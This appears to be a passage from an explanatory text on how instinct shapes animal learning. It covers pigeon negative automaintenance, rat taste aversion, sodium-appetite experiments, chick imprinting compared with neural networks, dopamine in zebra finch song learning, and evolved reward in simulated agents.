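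Accidental reward is a poor explanation for the habits of the pigs and the raccoon, because those habits delayed the food. Experiments with pigeons also weaken it as a general explanation. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes how researchers trained pigeons to peck for food and then delivered the food regardless of what the birds did. Many pecks must still have come shortly before food, yet in many of these experiments pecking fell almost to zero.

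### Pigeons that peck away their own food

Brown and Jenkins ran a controlled test of the Brelands' idea with pigeons in 1968. They lit a small disc on the cage wall, called a key, shortly before delivering grain. The grain came whether or not the pigeons did anything. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, and most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Birds in control groups, for which the light did not come before the food, did not reliably peck. Learning to respond to a cue because it comes before something important is called Pavlovian conditioning, whereas instrumental conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions.

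However, food followed many of those pecks, so it might have strengthened them. Williams and Williams (1969) ruled this out by changing the procedure so that pecking the lit key turned off the light and cancelled the food. The pigeon got grain only if it didn't peck the key.

Most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a lot of food. One bird, P19, learned to hold back and collected more than 90 per cent of the food. The effect is usually called "negative automaintenance" because the pecking maintains itself even though it loses the birds food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reviews this experiment and the later ones.

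In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether the pigeons pecked because they found it rewarding to make the light go out. He left the light on after a peck but still cancelled the food, and the pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials.

The pecking makes sense if the light's value depends only on how often food follows it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of a peck equals the light's value, and that food is worth 1. A pigeon that pecks on 80 per cent of trials gets food on only 20 per cent, so the light's value falls towards 0.2 and the bird pecks less. Food then follows the light more often, and the value rises again. The value settles at 0.5, where the pigeon keeps losing half its food. A learner that kept a separate value for each action would give pecking a value of 0 and waiting a value of 1, so it would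 stop pecking.

Pigeons also seem to make two kinds of peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that rewarding or not rewarding pecks changed the number of long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern.

In another experiment, Williams and Williams lit a second key at the same time as the first. Pecks at this key had no effect on the food, and the pigeons came to prefer it. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched to the newly harmless key. Lesaint and colleagues show that the birds could do this without understanding what their pecks did. In their model, each key has a value that the bird updates when it attends to that key. Food always follows when the bird attends to the harmless key, but follows attention to the harmful key only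 if the bird doesn't peck it. The harmless key therefore ends up with the higher value and attracts the pecks.

The size of the original effect is in dispute. Sanabria and colleagues ran a similar procedure and saw far fewer pecks, about as many as pigeons make once a light no longer predicts food at all. Lesaint and colleagues explain the conflict by differences between birds. Their simulated pigeon has one system that plans ahead and another that is attracted to whatever has predicted food. It gives each action a score:

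score = (1 − w)A + wV

A is the action's value minus the value of the best available action, as estimated by the planning system. V is the learned value of the thing the action is directed at, and w is the weight of the attraction. V contributes nothing to refraining from a peck. If food is worth 1 and delay is ignored, pecking has A = −1, because it loses the food, and refraining has A = 0. Suppose the key has V = 0.5.

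| Simulated pigeon | w | Score for pecking | Score for refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like most of Williams and Williams's birds | 0.9 | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 |
| Like P19 and Sanabria's birds | 0.2 | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.70 | 0 |

Both birds know equally well that they lose the food if they peck, but only the second acts on this knowledge. If the model is right, an experimenter who judged the first pigeon by its behaviour alone would underestimate what it had learned.

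However, Lesaint and colleagues chose the weights by hand to match the results, and they left out a difference between the procedures. In Sanabria's version, the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the pigeon did, so a bird could peck many times in one trial. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. P19 is better evidence for differences between birds because it went through the same procedure as the pigeons that kept pecking.

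### Why rats blame the taste for illness and the light for shock

Instinct also affects which cues an animal learns from. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) let rats drink water sweetened with saccharin from a spout that set off a light and a noise with every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. After several rounds, they tested the rats with the taste alone, and with the light and noise without the taste.

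| Cue tested | Rats that had been ill | Rats that had been shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Strong avoidance | Little avoidance |
| Light and noise | Little avoidance | Strong avoidance |

A general-purpose learning rule can allow for some cues being more noticeable than others and some outcomes more powerful, often by making the learning rate a product, α = c × u, where c depends on the cue and u on the outcome. The rats that fell ill learned more about the taste than the light, which requires a larger c for taste, but the shocked rats learned more about the light, which requires a larger c for light. Since no values of c can meet both requirements, the rule needs a separate learning rate for each combination of cue and outcome, and it does not determine what those rates should be.

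Neither TD learning nor ANCCR, the two theories of the dopamine signal, gives a reason for the rat to treat the taste and the light differently, since both were present before every illness. In TD learning, a prediction error at the illness would change the connections of both cues. In ANCCR, a rat looking back from the illness would find that each cue had preceded it every time.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper reporting this result, and that he and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets, using pellet size and taste as the two cues. The rats learned to avoid pellets by size when shocked and by taste when made ill.

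However, the evidence had a serious gap. Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that neither experiment had a control group. A rat that has just been shocked might be jumpy about any light or noise, and a sick rat might be wary of any unfamiliar taste, even if neither has linked a cue to an outcome. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon pass. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They were wary of a new taste 35 minutes after an injection that made them ill, but not six hours after it.

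Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment to rule out these short-lived effects as an explanation. Each rat received one cue, either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either illness or shock. The next day it received the other punishment without a cue. All the conditioned rats had therefore been both ill and shocked, and rats given the same cue differed only in which punishment had followed it. In a test four days later, rats almost completely avoided the taste that had preceded illness and the light that had preceded shock. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning. In later experiments, Miller recorded reactions such as freezing and gaping instead of drinking and found the same pattern, so the result does not depend on how rats behave at a drinking spout.

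Adult rats might have learned the pattern from ordinary life. At every meal, a taste is followed by sensations in the gut, whereas sights and sounds more often come before something touches the skin. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested rat pups one day after birth. Newborn pups cannot see or hear, so the researchers used a smooth cardboard surface in place of the light and noise. Pups made ill avoided the taste but not the cardboard, and pups given shocks avoided the cardboard but not the taste. The pups had had little time to learn the pattern, and Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation.

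Adult rats can link a taste to an illness that starts hours later, and Domjan knows of no other kind of learning that bridges gaps of four to six hours. The newborn pups learned to avoid the taste only if the injection came immediately after it. They could already link the right kinds of events but not yet across a long delay, two abilities that textbooks tend to treat together.

The bias is strong, but under quite different conditions rats can learn to avoid a taste that comes before shock. There is also less evidence than the experiment's fame suggests. Of about three thousand published reports on taste aversion, Domjan counted fewer than a dozen that contain all four combinations of the two-by-two design, including five from his own laboratory.

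### A cue for disgusting salt that became attractive

The outcomes so far were always good or always bad, but the value of salt depends on the state of the body. A very salty drink disgusts a healthy rat, but a rat that lacks sodium will seek it out. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this change to test whether an animal has to learn from new experience that a cue has become worth approaching.

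Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. When one lever appeared, together with a sound, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

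After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that mimic sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared with no squirts, so the rats could not find out whether the salt now tasted different. The first time the salt lever slid out, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it within seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

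The researchers did not squirt the salt water again until later that day. This time the rats licked their paws and put out their tongues, as they do for pleasant tastes. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats had lost most of their attraction to the lever.

A stored value cannot produce this result. In TD learning, the lever's value changes only after a prediction error, and in every trial so far the lever had come before something unpleasant. Adding the body's condition to the description of the state doesn't help, because the rats had never met the lever while deficient in sodium. That new state would start with a value of zero, or with a negative value carried over from training, and neither would make a rat run to the lever.

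Robinson and Berridge use an earlier model in which a factor κ, set by the brain's current condition, adjusts the learned value. In simplified form, a lever's pull is r + log κ, where r is the value from training. If r = −1 for the salt lever, its pull is −1 when κ = 1 and −1 + 2.3 = 1.3 when κ = 10, which makes it attractive. Taken literally, the formula would add the same 2.3 to the sugar lever and to the lever that predicted nothing, but the rats treated both as before. The adjustment has to apply to salt alone, which means the rat must remember that this lever came before saltiness.

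Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats needed such a sensory memory. This matters for the claim that a learner's goal determines what it represents. The rats had stored what kind of bad thing followed the lever, although to avoid the lever in training they needed to know only that something bad followed it. A second unpleasant lever, for example one that came before a bitter taste, would have helped rule out the possibility that the drugs made every cue for an unpleasant taste attractive. That possibility seems unlikely, because in older experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, sodium-deficient rats drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had earlier come with salt, and returned to places where they had tasted it.

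The memory does not guide everything a rat does. In other experiments, newly sodium-deficient rats did not resume an action that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt again while deficient. Robinson and Berridge think the results differed because these experiments lacked a distinct cue like the lever, which can itself become attractive. If so, the same rat may be attracted to a cue for salt while still choosing actions based on salt's old value. The pigeons showed a similar mismatch between a cue's attraction and the consequences of acting on it.

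### Reward as a return to balance

The salt experiment suggests that reward should depend on what the body needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) put this into an equation. The body has set points, which are the levels of sodium, energy, temperature and so on that it works to maintain. Let H be its present condition and D(H) the distance between that condition and the set points. The reward for an event that changes the body from H to H′ is the amount by which the distance falls:

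r = D(H) − D(H′)

As an example, take sodium alone, with a set point of 10 and squirts of salt water that each add 2 units.

| Sodium before the squirt | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The same squirt of salt water punishes a rat that has enough sodium and rewards a rat that lacks it, and nobody has to adjust the reward by hand. Sugar water would act on a different set point, which would explain why the drugs did not change the rats' response to the sugar lever.

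A homeostatic reward alone does not explain the rats' first approach. Suppose a TD learner is trained with its sodium in balance until the lever's value is −2. Its sodium then drops to 4 and is held there, so every squirt is worth +2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's value after n squirts is 2 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ. It is −1.6 after one squirt and does not rise above zero until the seventh. The real rats approached the lever before receiving any squirts in the depleted state. To match them, the learner has to store the prediction that the lever brings salt and work out what salt would be worth in its present condition.

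The calculation also requires a link between the taste of salt and the body's sodium. The deficient rats showed pleasure when the salt water reached their tongues, before much of it could have entered the blood, so they must have used the taste to estimate the coming change in sodium. Since these rats had never before received salt when they needed it, they probably inherited at least part of that link.

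### What the learning rule no longer predicts

A defender of reinforcement theory can accept the results of all four experiments. The theory does not require an animal to start with no habits, or reward to be the same in every bodily state. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) made an early version of this argument by comparing reinforcement with natural selection, which can only act on existing variation. They proposed one set of principles to describe the behaviour an animal produces in a situation before any reinforcement, and another to describe how reinforcement eliminates some of that behaviour. They claimed that this approach could account for both instinctive drift and the pigeons' self-maintaining pecks.

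The reply is sound but incomplete. We would expect selection to eliminate a peck that always cancels the food, so the theory needs the further assumption that a light paired with food keeps producing new pecks, and this assumption explains most of the result. Explanations of the other experiments also depend on such additions. A table of learning rates for pairs of cues and outcomes can reproduce Garcia and Koelling's result, but the theorist has to fill in the table from results like theirs. The homeostatic equation needs a list of the body's set points and the tastes relevant to them.

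With these parts built in, reinforcement theory still predicts that pigs will learn to carry coins, that pigeons will start pecking a light only if it comes before food, and that rats will learn to avoid a cue only if an outcome follows it. It no longer predicts by itself what form an animal's behaviour will take, which of two equally reliable cues the animal will learn from, or whether a given outcome will be good or bad for it. Predicting those things requires studying the species, as Breland and Breland concluded after 14 years of training animals.

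As with the states in TD models, it would be better to measure these built-in parts beforehand than to choose them to fit the results. Researchers could first give pigeons the ordinary version of the task, in which pecking doesn't affect whether food arrives, and record which birds go to the light and which go to the food dispenser. On Lesaint and colleagues' account, the birds that go to the light should be the ones that later lose food when pecking the light cancels it.

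The salt experiment suggests that this may be too simple. Robinson and Berridge had sorted most of their rats in a similar way beforehand, into those that approached a cue for food and those that went to the dish. Both groups ran to the salt lever equally. The salt water went directly into the rat's mouth, so there was no dish to go to instead. How much weight an animal gives a cue may therefore depend as much on what else is available as on the animal.

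## Young birds that learn from an innate guide

Instinct interfered with what the Brelands tried to teach their pigs, but in some young birds it guides learning that nobody rewards. A newly hatched chick learns to recognise its mother without a food reward, and a young zebra finch learns a complicated song while practising alone.

### What a chick prefers before it has seen anything

A chick can walk soon after hatching and must stay close to its mother to survive. It learns what she looks like just by seeing her, which biologists call filial imprinting. Chicks in laboratories also imprint on plastic cylinders and shapes on a computer screen. As little as 15 minutes of exposure can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*.

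An animal that became attached to whatever it saw first could follow the wrong thing. Chicks inherit preferences that make this less likely. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala to a naturalistic social stimulus* describes an experiment in which chicks chose between a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, and a box with scrambled pieces of a stuffed jungle fowl stuck to its sides. The chicks preferred the intact bird, so the arrangement of the parts must have mattered. The head and neck seem to matter most.

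Chicks also prefer certain kinds of motion. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks that had hatched and lived in darkness saw animations made only of points of light. They tended to approach points that moved like an animal's body, even when the animal was a cat rather than a hen. So the inherited preference is for something like "an animal with a backbone", and the chick has to learn anything more specific.

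The preference and the memory depend on partly separate brain systems. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that researchers discovered the preference for face-like objects because it survived damage to the forebrain region thought to store information about the imprinting object. But the two systems also work together, since chicks imprint more strongly on objects they would have approached anyway.

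After imprinting, the object is rewarding in its own right, and chicks will work to see it. Imprinting has added the sight of the object to what counts as r, the reward in the first section's equations. The chick inherits a rough description of a mother and a readiness to become attached, and it learns the details from experience. They could hardly be inherited, since no two hens look exactly alike.

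### How much a network learns from a chick's view

To follow its mother, a chick has to recognise her from angles it has never seen. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University uses controlled rearing, in which the experimenter determines everything an animal sees, to study how much of this ability must be innate.

In one of Wood's experiments, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from various angles and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of angles, even when the new angle changed the image more than switching to the other object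 would have.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around in it, and trained neural networks on the pictures without labels or rewards. Some networks learned to make their internal activity more similar for pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other and less similar for other pairs. Others learned in much the same way from altered copies of single pictures.

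The researchers then froze each network, trained a linear probe to tell the two objects apart, and tested the probe on angles it had not seen. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

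All three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. This design builds in an assumption about how images are organised in space, which was enough for the largest network to score 76 per cent without any learning. But the smallest network scored close to chance before training and still learned the task. Pandey and colleagues also trained transformers, which lack this assumption, and these did as well as the chicks or better.

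The networks had much less visual experience than a chick. If a newborn chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it collects about three million images in its first week, while the largest training set had 80,000.

So a learner can develop features that distinguish objects from new angles without inherited knowledge of objects, but it needs a suitable learning rule and a body that moves around and produces many views. A controlled-rearing laboratory goes further in *Solving the origins of knowledge* (International Congress of Infant Studies), describing its networks as blank slates with no innate knowledge. That seems too strong, because a rule that treats images close together in time as alike has a built-in assumption that the world changes slowly.

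The probe also had an advantage over the chicks, because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects. Pandey and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by training a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object alone. The decoder then made larger errors on the unfamiliar object when attached to the convolutional network or to three of the four sizes of transformer.

Another of their experiments makes the main result harder to interpret. Networks trained on video from cameras people wore in everyday life scored about as well as those trained in the chamber. The probe therefore seems to measure general visual features rather than memory of a particular object. A chick also needs to remember the particular object, and the decoder comes closer to testing that.

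These networks had no preference for heads and necks and no drive to approach or follow the object. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) acknowledge in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* that their networks learned passively, whereas a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. The results suggest that a learner can form useful representations of objects without reward, but they do not explain why a chick seeks out one object.

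A chick's inherited preferences may not lead it to all the visual experience it needs. Chicks that have seen an object move too fast or too jerkily have trouble recognising it later, yet *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects in visually naïve chicks* reports that inexperienced chicks showed no sign of preferring slow objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks raised with line drawings recognised objects less well than chicks raised with objects that had surface features.

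Some of what looks inherited may be learned before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal sees anything. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that networks trained on simulated waves became sensitive to edges in their early layers and to shapes in their later layers. An animal might therefore inherit the source of the waves and a way to learn from them, rather than the edge detectors.

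### A memory that serves as the standard

Among zebra finches, only males sing. A young male memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, by about 35 days of age. He begins babbling at around 30 days, and over the next two months his sounds turn into syllables that he repeats in a fixed order. His song settles at around 90 days. During this period he may rehearse up to 10,000 times a day, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* (2025).

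Toutounji, Zai and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning the sound inventory of a complex vocal skill via an intrinsic reward* that songbirds can learn to copy a recording in complete isolation, when the only feedback is the sound of their own voice. They conclude that the reward must come from inside the bird and depend on how closely its song resembles the one it remembers.

The bird could turn its memory into a reinforcement signal by comparing each attempt at a syllable with it. The bird sings the syllable a little differently each time, and the closeness of the match would serve as the reward, as juice did for Schultz's monkeys. The bird would then take how close a match it achieved and subtract how close a match it expected, based on its recent attempts. Neuroscientists call the difference the performance prediction error.

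Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, describe a simple actor–critic model that learns in this way. The policy π is the bird's current average version of a syllable, and e is the random variation in one rendition. R is the score for the match, and V is the score the bird expects:

δ = R − V

π := π + αδe

V := V + βδ

α and β set the learning speeds. Suppose the bird remembers a syllable with a pitch of 700 hertz but sings it at 600 hertz on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, let R be minus the distance from 700, so that V is about −100, and let α be 0.005. The last column of the table gives the change in pitch if the bird learned from R alone, without subtracting what it expected.

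| Rendition | e | R | δ | Change in average pitch | Change without the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 Hz | +20 | −80 | +20 | +2 Hz | −8 Hz |
| 580 Hz | −20 | −120 | −20 | +2 Hz | +12 Hz |

With the prediction error, both renditions move the average pitch towards the memory. The better one pulls the pitch up, and the worse one pushes it away from the lower notes. Without the expectation, the average change is still +2, but a single rendition can move the pitch away from the memory. Designers of policy-gradient methods subtract an estimate of value to reduce noise in the same way.

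In this account, a young male finch must store a representation of his tutor's song by listening before matching it can be rewarding. This representation therefore determines his goal, though a learner's goal may also determine what it represents.

A real song has several syllables, so the bird also needs a rule for which syllable should match which part of the memory. Toutounji and colleagues propose that each remembered syllable is scored only on its best match, and that the bird adds up these scores. Suppose two of the bird's syllables match the same remembered syllable, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.8, and nothing matches a second remembered syllable. The total is 0.9, because the poorer match adds nothing. If the poorer one changes until it matches the second remembered syllable at 0.7, the total rises to 1.6. The rule therefore rewards the bird for learning the whole song rather than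 several copies of one syllable.

They also tested how close a match must be to produce any reward. They played juveniles a new song in which the pitch of a syllable had moved by two semitones, and fitted models to ten of the resulting learning curves. A model in which reward falls sharply to almost nothing beyond a certain distance fitted best for eight of them. When they compared simulated learning curves with the real ones, this kind of reward was best in only six cases, so the evidence for a sharp limit is moderate.

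### Dopamine after better and worse renditions

Experiments on adult finches had already suggested that dopamine carries a signal like δ. The Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* describes one from 2016, in which Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues sometimes distorted a bird's song as it sang. Dopamine fell when the bird heard a distorted version and rose when it heard its song undistorted. Ordinary song should be a pleasant surprise to an adult only if the bird has come to expect distortion.

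Kasdin, Gadagkar and colleagues looked for the same signal in birds that were still learning. They put a protein that glows in response to dopamine into Area X of six young males. Area X is the song-related part of a songbird's basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. An optical fibre picked up the glow while the birds practised, from day 61 to day 100. The team could follow 25 different syllables across the six birds.

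The team scored each rendition by describing its sound with 124 numbers, condensing them to 23, and measuring its distance from the bird's typical adult version of the syllable. A rendition's relative quality is how much closer it is to the adult version than the previous 11 renditions were on average.

Suppose the distances of the previous 11 renditions are 9, 8, 7, 8, 9, 7, 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8, which average 8. If the next rendition has a distance of 6, its relative quality is 8 − 6 = +2. Two weeks later the bird has improved and the average is 4. A rendition with a distance of 5 now has a relative quality of 4 − 5 = −1, although it is closer to the adult song than the earlier rendition at 6. If dopamine signals a performance prediction error, it should rise after the rendition at 6 and fall after the one at 5.

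Kasdin and colleagues compared the best and worst tenth of each day's renditions by this measure. Because singing itself raises dopamine in Area X, they first subtracted the day's average response to each syllable. Relative to that average, dopamine rose after the best renditions of 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst renditions of all 25. The changes peaked about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. The response also increased steadily from the worst tenth to the best, so the signal reflected how good a rendition was.

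The researchers separately tested whether expectation affects dopamine. Good earlier renditions lowered the dopamine response to the current one, and recent renditions generally had more effect than older ones. The response therefore did not depend only on how far the current rendition was from a fixed standard. Predictions of dopamine were most accurate when they took into account about 11 earlier renditions on average, so the team used 11 in its measure.

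A teaching signal should also affect what the bird sings next. For blocks of 150 renditions, the team identified which change in sound was associated with the highest dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions on the same day, the syllables tended to shift in that direction. The shift was 15 per cent as large as their movement directly towards the adult song.

This could happen if the song was already moving in that direction and dopamine followed its progress. To test this, Kasdin and colleagues looked at periods when a syllable's development changed direction sharply. Dopamine was related to the syllable's direction after the change, not before it.

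### Whose song is the standard?

The measure of quality compares each rendition with the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's, so the main result could look the same even if the memory of the tutor played no part. Suppose that dopamine instead rewarded low notes because of an inborn preference, and that this reward shaped the song. The adult song would then have low notes, low renditions would count as closer to it, and dopamine would still rise after the "better" ones.

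Kasdin and colleagues have some evidence against this possibility, but only from three syllables. In each, the tutor's version contained an element that the young bird's early versions lacked. On a day when about half of the young bird's renditions had the new element, dopamine was higher after those that had it. This links the dopamine signal to the tutor's song.

Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds*, recorded single neurons in LMAN, a forebrain area in the song-learning circuit, while young finches sang, and compared the birds' syllables with the tutor's. The firing of some neurons rose or fell with the similarity between the two. This shows that the young bird's brain has information about how well its song matches the tutor's, although the recorded neurons were not dopamine neurons. Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge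 that nobody yet knows how the brain stores the song or how it makes the comparison that dopamine neurons would need.

### Changing the signal to see what happens

The recordings cannot prove that dopamine causes learning, since some other signal might drive both the dopamine and the later changes in song. Kasdin and colleagues say proving this would require exciting or silencing dopamine after particular syllables while a young bird is learning.

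Earlier experiments of this kind, mostly in adults, give good reason to expect dopamine to play a causal role. As Kasdin and colleagues recount, researchers used light to excite dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. Because the experimenters chose which renditions to reinforce, a hidden cause inside the bird cannot explain this result. Disrupting dopamine made birds worse at changing their pitch. Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, found that depleting dopamine also disrupted the way Bengalese finches adjusted their song when they heard it through headphones with the pitch shifted.

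Small changes to a finished song may not depend on the same process as learning the song. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, studied juveniles and also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each rendition. Young birds given drugs that blocked dopamine signals in the basal ganglia made less progress. Richard Mooney, one of the researchers, explained in Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) that these birds kept singing but seemed unable to learn from their practice. This shows that learning needs dopamine, but not that it needs the prediction error in particular, because the drugs blocked the signal after good and bad renditions alike.

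Qi and colleagues also found that some of the dopamine in this region comes from the midbrain neurons known from reward experiments. The brain areas that produce the song also raise dopamine, through another chemical, acetylcholine. Dopamine rises whenever a young bird sings, even badly, and it rises more when he sings well for his age. Only dopamine follows the quality of the song, but drugs that block acetylcholine also impair learning.

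A dopamine rise that comes with all singing need not mislead the bird. In the example with pitch, adding 50 to both prediction errors turns +20 and −20 into +70 and +30. The changes in pitch become +7 and −3 hertz, which still average +2. The extra dopamine adds noise but does not change the average direction of learning. It is therefore puzzling that birds need the acetylcholine. Perhaps dopamine must be high before a dip after a bad rendition can register, or acetylcholine may affect learning independently of dopamine.

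In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, identified the connections between the forebrain and the basal ganglia that drive the initial, rapid changes in a juvenile's song. These changes take hours to consolidate. When the team briefly increased the activity of the cells that receive these connections, learning sped up for a short time and the song showed lasting changes.

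Dopamine also seems to have a role after learning is over. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) examined dopamine over the whole motif, the sequence of syllables, about one second long, that an adult repeats. In five juveniles, the dopamine peak moved from the end of the motif towards its beginning between days 63 and 91. TD learning predicts this kind of backward shift, but Burke and colleagues' mice had not shown the order of changes that should go with it.

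Xiao and Roberts then used light to silence dopamine fibres in adults for a tenth of a second during each song. The song deteriorated in seven of ten birds when the silencing came near the start or end of the motif, but in only one of seven when it came in the middle. Some birds lost nearly all the syllables they had learned. The damage developed over days and was often worst after the silencing had stopped. The birds still sang as much as before. Exciting the same fibres near the start or end of the motif had no clear effect in five birds.

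The performance prediction error does not easily explain this. If silencing dopamine only made a rendition seem worse than expected, the song should have changed most during the silencing and recovered afterward, as it does when researchers disturb dopamine within the motif. The burst at the start of the song may instead help keep a learned sequence intact.

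## Simulated agents whose rewards were evolved or learned

A young finch generates its own reward by comparing its song with its memory of its tutor's, but it has to inherit whatever makes a close match rewarding. That mechanism presumably evolved over far more generations than anyone can observe. In a simulation, researchers can run many generations and switch off evolution or learning to see what each contributes.

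### A standard fixed at birth

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. They simulated a grid world with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the creature could see and how much energy it had, and output a number rating how good the situation was. The action network chose which of the four neighbouring squares to move to. Each creature inherited the starting weights of both networks. Learning changed the action network during the creature's life, but the evaluation network stayed the same.

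The reinforcement signal was the change in the evaluation, E, from one moment to the next:

signal = E(s′) − E(s)

Suppose E is 0.2 on open ground and 0.6 next to a plant. A creature that steps from open ground to a plant gets a signal of +0.4, and the learning rule makes that step more likely in similar situations. The signal is the TD error with r = 0 and γ = 1, except that learning never corrects E. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) therefore classify what Ackley and Littman evolved as secondary reward, which is closer to value than to primary reward.

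No programmer specified that food was good. A creature whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would learn to walk towards them, and would probably die before it had enough energy to reproduce. Creatures that reproduced passed on their weights with small random changes, sometimes mixed with a neighbour's weights.

Populations with both evolution and learning survived longest. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) reports that populations with learning alone died out only slightly sooner on average, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner. However, Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests and few of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran 4,000 trials of each kind and stopped every trial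 after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Learning alone again did almost as well as learning and evolution together. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, probably because 2,000 steps is too little time for selection to work. Ackley and Littman followed one well-adapted population for more than three million steps.

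Learning alone did surprisingly well, given that creatures that inherit nothing should have random evaluation networks and therefore arbitrary goals. This may be because a useful goal is easier to get by luck than a useful policy. A random evaluation network has about one chance in two of rating a nearby plant as good, while a random policy has about one chance in four of moving towards it. A population also counts as alive as long as any member is, so a few lucky creatures may be enough.

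Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with lists of two if-then rules whose conditions the creature could adjust. Learning-only populations then survived about 135 steps longer, whereas adding evolution to the neural version lengthened survival by about 61 steps. At least over short runs, the form of the policy affected survival more than evolution, which could not change that form in these simulations.

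### How learned behaviour becomes inherited

Ackley and Littman also looked at how the genes for approaching food changed over a long run. In early generations, the genes that made E high near food were much the same in every creature, while those for the action network's starting weights varied. Mutation keeps adding variety, so a gene that stays uniform is probably under selection. Creatures at this stage had to learn to approach food, so they needed an E that was high near food. Later, the action genes became uniform and the evaluation genes began to vary, because by then creatures approached food from birth.

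Biologists call this shift from learned to innate behaviour the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps creatures alive, which gives mutations time to make the same behaviour innate. Parents don't need to pass on what they have learned.

Mitchell and Forrest explain the effect with a model by Hinton and Nowlan. Each individual has 20 connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings is useful. A gene can fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it open. Individuals get 1,000 tries at guessing their open connections, and those that succeed sooner have more offspring.

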